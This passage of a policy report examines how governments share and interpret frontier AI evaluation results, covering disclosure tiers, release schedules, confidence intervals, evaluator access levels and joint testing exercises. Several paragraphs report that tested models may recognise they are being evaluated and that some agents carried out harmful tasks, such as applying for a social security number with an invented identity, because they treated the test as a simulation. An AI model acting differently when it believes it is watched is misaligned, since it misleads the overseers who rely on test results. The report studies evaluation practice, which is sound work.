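Some of the information did arrive in time. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview the week after Anthropic announced the model, and cyber agencies anywhere could read them that day. But ENISA waited three months for a model that Anthropic had offered it in June, and then received the older version. In Australia, the warning came 84 days after the event and took another nine days to reach the country's AI institute.

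The cases differ more sharply in whether the recipient could check what it had learned. BSI could not check what Anthropic's staff told it about Mythos Preview, and most readers of AISI's report could not repeat the tests because they had no access to the model. OpenAI's email came late, but it named the affected page, described the method and offered supporting evidence, and Services Australia could confirm the flaw by examining its own server. A government can rarely check findings about a frontier model this way, because few of them concern something it owns.

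Australia also had people who could use the information. Services Australia runs a 24-hour security centre, and its analysts confirmed the flaw within days of taking up the email. A state without such a centre might not have known what to do with the email, even if it had arrived on the day of the breach. But Australia was still slow to act on it. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the information then took a week to get from the agency to the prime minister's office. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* therefore examined how agencies share information with each other as well as what companies should report.

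The governments had least success in challenging decisions. In April the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, formerly of Argentina's central bank, complained that a company could restrict access to frontier AI by criteria that were "opaque and unappealable". After June the same was true of the US government's criteria. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that American groups from both left and right had asked the government to publish its security framework for AI. Foreign governments had no formal way to contest a decision made under that framework. Britain got its access back by lobbying privately, which a close ally with a well-known institute can do, but the Gambia would have had nobody to lobby.

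## Which results can be shared, with whom and when?

AISI's main result for Mythos Preview is that the model completed 3 network attacks in 10 attempts. A foreign bank supervisor can use that result, and an attacker can do little with it. The full record of the attempts would show how the model got in, which could help an attacker a great deal. A tester who wants to share results therefore has to decide separately whether to share the main result and whether to share the full record.

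An evaluation typically leaves the tester with seven kinds of material:

| Material | How it helps another government | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, such as "over the danger threshold" | Tells officials whether they need to act | Shows rivals what an unreleased model can do |
| Scores, with their uncertainty | Let staff compare models and see how firm the finding is | Shows rivals which lines of research are paying off |
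| The method | Lets staff judge whether the test fits their worry, and perhaps repeat it | Teaches others to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Model version and settings | Show whether the finding applies to the model on sale | Reveals how the developer sets up and protects the model |
| Test items | Let staff run the same test on other models | Spreads hazardous information, and lets developers train on the answers |
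| Transcripts, the records of what the model did | Let staff check the tester's reading of each attempt | Gives attackers worked examples |
| Weaknesses discovered | Tell defenders what to fix | Tells attackers what to exploit before anyone has fixed it |

A government that receives only the finding and the scores can use the tester's interpretation but can't check it, like a country that got the test ban experts' short signal reports without the waveforms.

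Tests can reveal two kinds of weakness, which different people can fix. If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer has to block it. If the model finds a flaw in someone else's software during a test, the software's owner needs to know, and the developer may be unable to help.

A test method can be more sensitive than it looks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The technique is valuable to testers, but it also made models much better at many tasks, and some models now have it in their standing instructions. A good measure of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability track their progress. The authors worry less about tests for false or biased content, which need no military or security secrets, and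 they think worldwide cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages. So the tests that a bank in Maputo needs for everyday Portuguese are probably among the easiest to share, and Mozambicans could help to write them.

### Thurnherr's framework

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to make these decisions and advises the British and American AI institutes on what to share with the rest of the Network, a group of government institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

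When information seems worth sharing, an official would ask whether it includes sensitive or proprietary research, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. The official would answer each question with no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, the institute withholds it from the Network for now but might still share it with a trusted ally. Otherwise, the institute decides case by case.

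Thurnherr uses these rules to sort information into three tiers:

| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons and strategy for running an institute; standards for evaluation and for risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests made after release; results of tests made before release, once the model is out |
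| "High Trust": keep from the Network by default | Results of tests made before release, while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; proprietary information such as model weights; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The same pre-release result thus appears in two tiers, depending on whether the model has been released. Before release, a leak could reveal to the developer's competitors what is coming and help a rival state catch up. The institute could also lose its access, because a developer with no legal duty to share models can stop doing so. After release, competitors and customers can test the model themselves, so the result reveals much less. It does not drop to the lowest-risk tier, because a detailed report may still upset the developer or help someone misuse the model.

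Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and says future work should split its broad categories into finer ones. The placements would also change if an institute gained the power to compel companies to share information, since losing their goodwill would then matter less. The EU's AI Office is closer to having that power than AISI is.

The framework also centers on British and American interests. Thurnherr argues that sharing would benefit both countries by spreading common standards, building trust and creating more institutes able to take on some of the work. That is a sensible way to persuade the two governments that held most of the information, but it gives full weight to the harm from a leak and counts the harm to a country that got no warning only indirectly.

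### A government that must prepare before release

Suppose a cyber agency needs three weeks to prepare hospitals and banks for a model that is unusually good at breaking into networks. Under Thurnherr's placements, the agency would by default get nothing until release day, when criminals could start using the model too. Even then, the institute holding the results would have to decide whether to share them.

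Testing a particular bank's network probably requires the model itself, as Germany's central bank argued, according to The Next Web, but much useful preparation does not. An agency that knows roughly what is coming and when can tell hospitals to install overdue updates, disconnect old systems and put more staff on call. Anthropic planned to share findings in this way by briefing the Financial Stability Board. Reuters reported that the briefing would cover weaknesses Mythos Preview had identified in the global financial system.

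Thurnherr's placement looks about right for detailed results but too strict for a short warning. If a warning leaked, competitors would learn something about an unreleased model, but an attacker would learn very little of use. Thurnherr accepts that less detailed reports of cyber incidents could go to more recipients, and the same reasoning applies to short warnings.

The framework also treats release as a single date, but several of the strongest models of 2026 came out in stages. The reported unauthorized use of Mythos Preview suggests that a model can leak during the first stage. For warning other governments, it would be safer to count from the day a model first leaves the developer than from the day the public can buy it.

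Incident reports need a similar adjustment. Thurnherr restricts them because they could reveal weaknesses in an AI company's security and help thieves steal a model. But in the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the crucial details concerned an Australian server, and keeping them from Australia protected nobody. If a model has attacked a state's systems, that state should get the incident report at once, whatever tier the rest of the case belongs in.

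American practice in 2026 was stricter than Thurnherr's framework, even for information in the easiest tier to share. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards by default, including which models to test and how. But in June, US officials told the government's testing centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected that month, arguing that publication helped America compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That month the administration also declined to release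 key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government may have good reason to keep some details of its testing secret, since developers could train their models to do well on a published benchmark. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which kinds of model the government tests.

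### The Canadian guidance

Canada's institute starts from the opposite default. In guidance dated 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, it advises evaluators to maximize transparency and to justify what they leave out. It wants every report to contain at least:

- the purpose of the test, and the kind of use it is meant to represent, such as an ordinary customer or a determined criminal;
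- the method, including how the evaluator scored the answers and how far people checked any automatic scoring;
- the version of the model or system, and its settings;
- the limits of the result, including the statistical uncertainty;
- any conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to the developer.

A bank supervisor reading AISI's April findings would have needed most of these. The purpose and limits matter most to someone who can't repeat the test, because they show which questions the result doesn't answer.

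How much detail to include depends on the reader. The institute distinguishes three groups: the developers or owners of the system, trusted actors such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and the public. Developers may need a full account of every weakness so they can fix it. Trusted actors may receive sensitive information under suitable controls. The public should get enough detail to understand and assess the result, but not so much that it helps people misuse the system.

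The institute uses "selective disclosure" to mean that the evaluator publishes the purpose, method and findings but withholds details that would aid misuse or spoil the test. It names three kinds of material to withhold and, for two of them, suggests something to publish instead.

Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks may contain hazardous answers. The evaluator can describe how it wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps publish harmless invented examples. For a successful jailbreak, it can describe the test in general terms but leave out the prompts and anything that would let a reader work them out. It can send the details securely to the developer or to a government institute.

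The third kind is harmless material that loses its value once it is public. If a developer's next model trains on the published questions, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the institute wants evaluators to keep a large share of their questions secret. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. Government institutes are well placed to hold the secret set because they don't sell models.

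UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Canadian institute's guidance as a case for "maximum transparency". The Canadian institute expects evaluators to publish the method unless doing so would be dangerous or spoil the test, while Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share a detailed method even with other institutes. Thurnherr also treats commercial secrecy as a reason for caution. The Canadian list of things to withhold doesn't include commercial secrets, so a developer could not use it to suppress a result just because the result was bad for business. Thurnherr's questions, however, don't cover the risk that publishing a test makes it useless.

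The Canadian guidance covers what a report should contain but sets no timetable, so a tester could follow it for the contents and use an amended version of Thurnherr's framework for the dates.

### A worked release schedule

A hypothetical developer gives its new model, Heron, to a government institute on day 1. It plans to release the model to trusted partners on day 31 and put it on general sale on day 61. The first 30 days match the longest review the June order allows. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

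The institute has decided in advance that a model is over its threshold for cyber offence if it completes a particular simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. Heron completes it in 6. The results could go out as follows:

| Day | The developer receives | A vetted government receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: first tests put Heron over the threshold | All the results, including transcripts and any way round the safeguards | Nothing | Nothing |
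| 15: a second team confirms the result | The text of the warning, with one day to correct errors | On day 16, a two-page warning: the finding, how sure the institute is, which kinds of organization are most exposed, how to prepare, and the planned dates | Nothing |
| 31: trusted partners get Heron | Tests of its repairs to the safeguards | A report with all the Canadian minimum contents, including the scores and their uncertainty | A notice that a model over the threshold is in limited use, with advice on defence |
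| 61: Heron goes on general sale | Tests of the version on sale | The same tests, and supervised reading of selected transcripts | A report with the Canadian minimum contents, the score of 6 in 10 with its 95% range (about 31% to 83%), and a list of what the institute has withheld and why |
| 180: the institute reviews what it withheld | Anything new | Any details that are now safe to send | Any details that are now safe to publish |

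The developer gets the warning first because only the developer can repair Heron's safeguards. It can correct the warning but can't veto it. If developers had a veto, those with the worst results would have the most reason to delay the warning.

The day-16 warning is the main change from Thurnherr's placements. It reaches a vetted government 15 days before the trusted partners receive the model and 45 days before everyone else does. If the warning leaks, the institute publishes the day-31 notice immediately so that other countries don't have to rely on rumour.

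The institute has a separate process for flaws that Heron finds in other companies' software. It reports each flaw to the software's owner as soon as it can confirm the problem. The vetted government learns that an important update is coming, but doesn't get the details before the update is released. Otherwise, a government agency might be tempted to use the flaw for spying, and vetting probably wouldn't remove that temptation.

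Vetting also has to cover what happens to the documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study supported by Google, proposes controls for outside evaluators that would also suit a receiving government. Only people who need the information would get it, they would get no more than the task required, and their access would end on a set date. The study lists access that continues after the work is over as a separate risk. In the example, a named official at the cyber agency could read the transcripts on the institute's premises for two weeks but could not take copies away.

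The institute tests Heron again on day 61 because the developer may have changed it since day 1. If the developer were American, the schedule would probably also need the US government's consent.

### Would tiers keep the same countries out?

Critics of this approach can object that a formal "vetted" tier could give well-connected countries the same advantage they had in the spring of 2026, when they learned more than others. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the Bank of England, while the European Central Bank had to warn the eurozone's banks without an equivalent briefing. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that three Japanese banks got access to Mythos after the US treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board after a request from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also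 the governor of the Bank of England.

Neither framework rules this out. Thurnherr would let an institute share sensitive results with chosen allies. The Canadian institute gives the Network's members as examples of trustworthy recipients but does not say how another government could qualify. According to UK AISI, the members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Only one member is in Africa and none is in Latin America. In the Heron example, Mozambique would probably hear nothing until day 31.

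An institute could publish clear criteria for receiving its results. For example, a government might need a named office and secure storage, and have to promise to keep the results confidential and use them only for defence. The institute could then admit any state that met the criteria, give reasons when it refused one, and remove a member only for breaking the rules. Brazil or Mozambique would at least know what to work towards, and would have grounds for complaint if the institute refused them even though they met the criteria.

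Neutral criteria could still exclude mostly poor states, because secure storage and vetted staff cost money. The test ban had this problem with its data accounts and needed donated equipment to reduce it. Criteria also bind only those who agree to them. AISI would have met any reasonable standard in September, but it still did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* linked this to fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

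A guaranteed minimum would protect states that fail the criteria or have not yet applied. For Heron, it could be a shorter version of the day-16 warning, without the model's name or release dates, sent to one designated office in every country. With nearly 200 recipients, the institute would have to assume that the warning would become public within days, so it should include only what it would be willing to publish. It could reasonably publish the warning on day 16 instead, but sending it privately might give defenders a few days before criminals knew what to expect. Those days would help only if the designated offices read their mail promptly, and even Australia's did not.

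The minimum could not include everything, because a transcript of a successful attack might help someone repeat it. The test ban's data service in Vienna can safely send its raw recordings to every signatory because a seismogram doesn't help anyone build a bomb. The supervisor in Maputo could still get the warning in time to act on it, but would have to trust the institute's result without seeing the transcript.

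## How can a government judge a result it cannot reproduce?

A supervisor in Maputo who receives a score without the transcripts cannot rerun the test. But evaluators know most of the ways tests go wrong, and a good report gives an outsider enough detail to check for them. Some errors make a model look weaker or safer than it is, some make it look stronger, and a few can do either.

### How a reported result can mislead

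The result may describe a different model. AISI's first findings on Mythos Preview, for instance, understated what the newer version with the same name could do. Copies of the same version can also perform differently depending on who runs them. Companies that host models sometimes compress them to save memory or limit how much text they can take in, and a mistake in the hosting software can make answers worse without causing an obvious error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to try a few questions first, compare the scores with the developer's or other published ones, and investigate any large gap. This is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score falls short of the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

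A model may have failed because the test was faulty. In 2025 several members of the Network gave two models 79 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. In one exercise, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of the mistake. Another exercise required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. They think more capable models would probably have worked around the faults, so not all these failures can be attributed to the test. But anyone who saw only the success rates would have attributed all of them to the models.

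A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. In another part of the same exercise, the testers asked agents to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. One agent did so, while remarking that it was simulating "a real-world application process" and that people should use such simulations responsibly. The testers noticed at least seven cases of this kind in English. These agents may have been more willing to do harm because they thought nothing was at stake.

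The opposite mistake is more worrying for a government relying on a good result. The evaluation company Apollo found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognized the tests (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to report any remark that shows a model has recognized the test. But the absence of such remarks proves little, because there is no settled way to measure recognition that a model doesn't put into words.

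Finally, the published version may leave out something awkward. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty, so a government planning around it could not have known how close the figure was to two.

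### What does a score of 83 out of 100 mean?

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed 83 of 100 tasks. Those tasks are a sample of all the similar ones the evaluator might have set, and a different 100 would probably have produced a slightly different score. So the supervisor needs to know which underlying success rates could plausibly have led to a score of 83.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, its scores on sets of 100 tasks will scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). About 95% of them will fall within 1.96 standard deviations. A rate *p* is therefore compatible with the result if

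|0.83 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100).

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms shows that the limits are the solutions of

1.0384*p*² − 1.6984*p* + 0.6889 = 0,

which are about 0.7445 and 0.891. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 74% to 89%. If the true rate were 74%, a score of 83 would be about as high as luck would normally take the model, and if it were 89%, about as low.

Statisticians call this the Wilson interval, and an analyst can calculate it from any report that gives the number of tasks and successes. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed a network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from about 11% to 60%. AISI showed that the model could carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

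Now suppose that a rival model completes 87 of 100 tasks, and its developer advertises it as the better one. The rival's interval is about 79% to 92%, so the two intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle the matter, however, and it is better to calculate the uncertainty of the gap directly. Its standard error is

√(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) ≈ 0.050,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points. The rival's lead could therefore be anything from −6 points to +14. If both models really succeeded 85% of the time, a gap of four points or more would turn up in nearly half of all such comparisons. With these success rates, each model would have to attempt about 610 tasks before the margin shrank to four points.

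If both models attempted the same tasks and the report lists each result, the analyst can make a more precise comparison by looking only at the tasks that one model completed and the other did not. Suppose the rival completed all 83 tasks that the first model completed, plus four more. If the models were equally good, four differing results would all favour the same model one time in eight, so even this would be weak evidence that the rival is better.

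These calculations account only for chance in the choice of tasks. The interval does not widen when the instructions contain a mistake or when the model has seen the answers in training. It can also be too narrow if an evaluator counts ten attempts at each of ten tasks as 100 tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

Good practice can also make an interval wider. Evaluators usually adjust their prompts to draw out a model's ability. If they keep adjusting until the score on a fixed set of questions goes up, they may only have fitted the prompts to those questions. The Network's guidance calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation, and suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and keeping the rest unseen for the final score. With 100 questions, that might leave 25. A model that gets 21 of the 25 right has an interval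 of about 65% to 94%. An evaluator who used all 100 questions for both purposes would report a narrower interval, but the result would be less trustworthy because the prompts might have been fitted to those questions.

### How much could the evaluator see?

A finding of "no dangerous ability" is only as reliable as the search behind it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels for describing an outside evaluator's access. They discuss what an evaluator can conclude at each level, and the last column of the table below applies their reasoning to a government that only reads the results.

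| Access level | What the evaluator can do | What a recipient may infer |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Question the model before release and read its answers and written reasoning; use a version that doesn't refuse; switch safety filters off | The evaluator would probably have found obvious dangers. A clean result says little about hidden ones |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further on chosen data, see how likely it was to produce each word, and see how the safety filters respond | A clean result is more convincing, because the evaluator could try to bring out abilities that prompts alone might miss |
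| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and read the developer's full test reports and transcripts | A clean result is the best evidence available that an ability is absent and that the model isn't concealing it, but still not proof |

Access matters much less when the result is alarming. If an evaluator with AL1 access watches a model break into a network, the model can break into that network, whatever deeper access might show. The government still has to ask whether the evaluator scored the attempt correctly and whether the network resembled a real one. So it can often act on an alarming result from a brief test, but a reassuring one should barely affect its plans.

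An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities needs fewer attempts to estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer. If that happens 1% of the time, an evaluator who can only read the answers may have to ask hundreds of times to estimate the rate. The probabilities show how close the model came to the dangerous answer even when it gave a safe one. They also reveal something about how the developer built the model, which is one reason companies hesitate to share them.

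Charnock and colleagues also set a minimum time for evaluations, which is 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and longer for AL3. They follow the EU's code of practice, which treats 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they did not meet even the lowest minimum, however good their access was in other ways. The American order of June 2026 allows 30 days, or about 21 business days, so a US agency that used all of them would just meet that minimum.

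A developer that lets an evaluator train its model may still say little about its own tests, so it is worth asking about each kind of access separately. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was of some use, but METR had no way to check it.

When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no outside evaluator who had used white-box methods on a closed model. Anyone with enough computing power can use these methods on an open-weight model. A result for a DeepSeek model may therefore rest on much deeper access than a result for Claude, and a buyer comparing the two should allow for the difference.

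### Governments run the same tests

The Network's three published joint exercises are the best evidence of how much one government's result can differ from another's. They were meant to improve methods, so the participants used available models and mostly public tests.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Languages and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading comprehension; a multilingual test in 14 languages |
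| Multilingual, early 2025 | Singapore (lead), Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property or jailbreaks, in 10 languages |
| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine, with Singapore and Britain each leading a part | Two unnamed models in each part | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

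In the pilot, three experienced government teams gave the same public model the same public mathematics test. Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%. The teams exchanged their code and records and reviewed the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the gap came from how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and from limits on how long the model could reason. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If Singapore had tested the model alone, a reader would have had no reason to doubt the 89.9% score. A margin of error would not have helped either, since the British and American margins were only about half a point.

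The teams also differed on reading comprehension, where the model scored 73.3 out of 100 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. Nobody had made a mistake here. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. A hospital that plans to use a model with only basic instructions might learn more from the British score, and a government worried about a determined attacker more from the American one. Someone who received only one of the scores would need to know how the model had been instructed.

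The later exercises are less useful for comparing institutes, because Singapore ran most of the tests and the others mainly translated the questions and checked the answers. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), people rated about 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages, but within about 10 to 15 points of the English results.

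Much of the disagreement was between human graders and the AI model that graded the same answers. They differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often the tested model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user gave a name and an address and asked whether a lock of hair they had from that person could be used for a DNA test. The tested model added some caveats but explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, and the human rejected it because it made the test easier to carry out.

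Human graders had difficulties too. Canada's team translated the questions into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One question about misusing copyrighted work involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so there was nothing illegal for the model to refuse. A bank supervisor who reads that a model "respects the law" should ask which country's law the graders had in mind.

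Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. The AI graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. They usually erred on the lenient side, and one classed a transfer of money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. With 156 tasks in a language, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so most small differences between languages may be due to chance.

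Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part, which showed that results depend heavily on the choice of test. One model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on one set of exercises and 11% on a harder set, so a "hacking success rate" means very little without the name of the test. Changing the instructions made no significant difference, and the models gained almost nothing from being allowed more than a million tokens. But Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's tests of April 2026, so advice about how to test models can go out of date nearly as fast as the scores.

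A government can also take part in an exercise without learning to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found in the published records that the leading institutes ran the models every time, while no document shows Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the 2025 agent exercise, and Singapore ran them. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Their contribution was still valuable, because graders who speak Kiswahili can catch mistakes that an AI grader makes most often in that language. Neither 2025 exercise covered Portuguese, so the supervisor in Maputo would have no equivalent check.

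The guidance of July 2026 draws on this experience. It tells evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a sample of answers, and to keep complete records of what the model saw and wrote. They should also record the version, the host and all the settings, which would have saved the pilot teams some investigation. But the guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the special problems of testing agents, which matter a great deal to a bank. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a government that reads other people's reports gets a good list of what the evaluator should have done but has to work out for itself what to conclude from the results.

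### When the evaluator has something at stake

America's AI institute, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to CAISI, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It also judged the DeepSeek models weaker on most tests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

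A foreign buyer has good reason to be wary of this comparison, because a department that wanted American models to win chose the tests, the models and the headline. The choice of jailbreak matters especially. One that American developers could already block would make their models look safer than they are against a new attack. But DeepSeek had published its weights, so a foreign institute, or DeepSeek itself, could repeat CAISI's test of its models without asking the US government. CAISI also shares some of its tools, and the Network's 2025 hacking exercise used CAISI's version of one benchmark. The Chinese group that found safety gaps in a newer DeepSeek model in October 2026 had no obvious reason to favour American companies.

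The finding that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards therefore seems fairly safe to use. The size of the American advantage is less certain, and a gap measured in 2025 may not apply to newer models. A ministry choosing between an American model and a DeepSeek model could ask an evaluator to test both with jailbreaks that neither developer has seen.

METR, by contrast, depends on the companies it assesses for access. Adan and colleagues cite research on how such dependence can discourage evaluators from publishing findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody asks them to hold back. METR's record offers some reassurance. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR access again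 in August.

That visit led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but used the company's models for free in the work.

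METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling, which is probably all many officials abroad heard about.

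On Anthropic's own index of model ability, METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 95% interval alone would have given a reader too much confidence, because it didn't include the uncertainty about which analysis was right.

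Readers could not examine most of the evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to any competitor. But a company could give the same explanation for removing something embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which reason applied in a particular case.

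METR had, however, negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

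A foreign government could reasonably treat METR's conclusion as the judgement of an informed outsider who had seen much more than the public, but it should not treat it as a measurement that somebody else could confirm. An informed judgement may be enough for deciding how soon to update a cyber defence plan. But if one state accused another state's company of breaking an agreement, the company would want to see the missing evidence.

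### Questions for any report

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree that evaluators should describe each test separately and explain their main findings in terms non-specialists can understand (*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). They haven't agreed on how closely reports should follow a template, so the answers to basic questions may be anywhere in a report or missing.

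An office with two or three analysts could send the evaluator the same questions every time. It should question reassuring results most closely, because an evaluator can miss a real danger in many more ways than it can report a false one.

1. **Which exact version did you test, who hosted it, and is it the one we would get?** For now the answer usually rests on the developer's word, though signed records from secure hardware might one day support it.
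2. **What were you trying to find out, and did you decide that before you saw any results?** A test of everyday usefulness can't answer a question about attackers.
3. **How many different tasks did you set, and how many times did the model try each one?** With the number of successes, this is enough to calculate a rough interval if the report doesn't give one.
4. **What did you do to get the best out of the model, and did you take the final score from questions you had kept aside?**
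5. **What access did you have, for how many working days, and what did you ask for and not get?** A refused request may show where the test was weakest.
6. **Who or what graded the answers, and how often did people disagree with the automatic grader in our language?** If nobody checked in that language, the office could grade 50 answers itself.
7. **Did anyone read the transcripts of failed attempts, and did the model ever mention that it was being tested?** Broken test equipment often shows up there first.
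8. **What has someone removed from this report, who decided to remove it, and would your conclusion stand without it?**
9. **Who paid for the work or supplied the model, and could a different result have cost you money or future access?**
10. **Has anyone with different interests tested the same model, and if their result differed, have you compared your code and transcripts with theirs?** In the 2024 pilot, that comparison turned a gap of more than six points between Singapore and the United States into one of 0.2.

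## Can technical checks reduce the trust required?

Even if an evaluator answered all ten of those questions, an office in Maputo would still have to take its word. But some of the answers are facts: which model the evaluator tested, which test questions it used, and whether anyone has changed the records since. Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools that let a recipient confirm such facts without receiving the model or the secret test questions, though the tools can't show whether the test was a good one.

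### Fingerprints that expose a change

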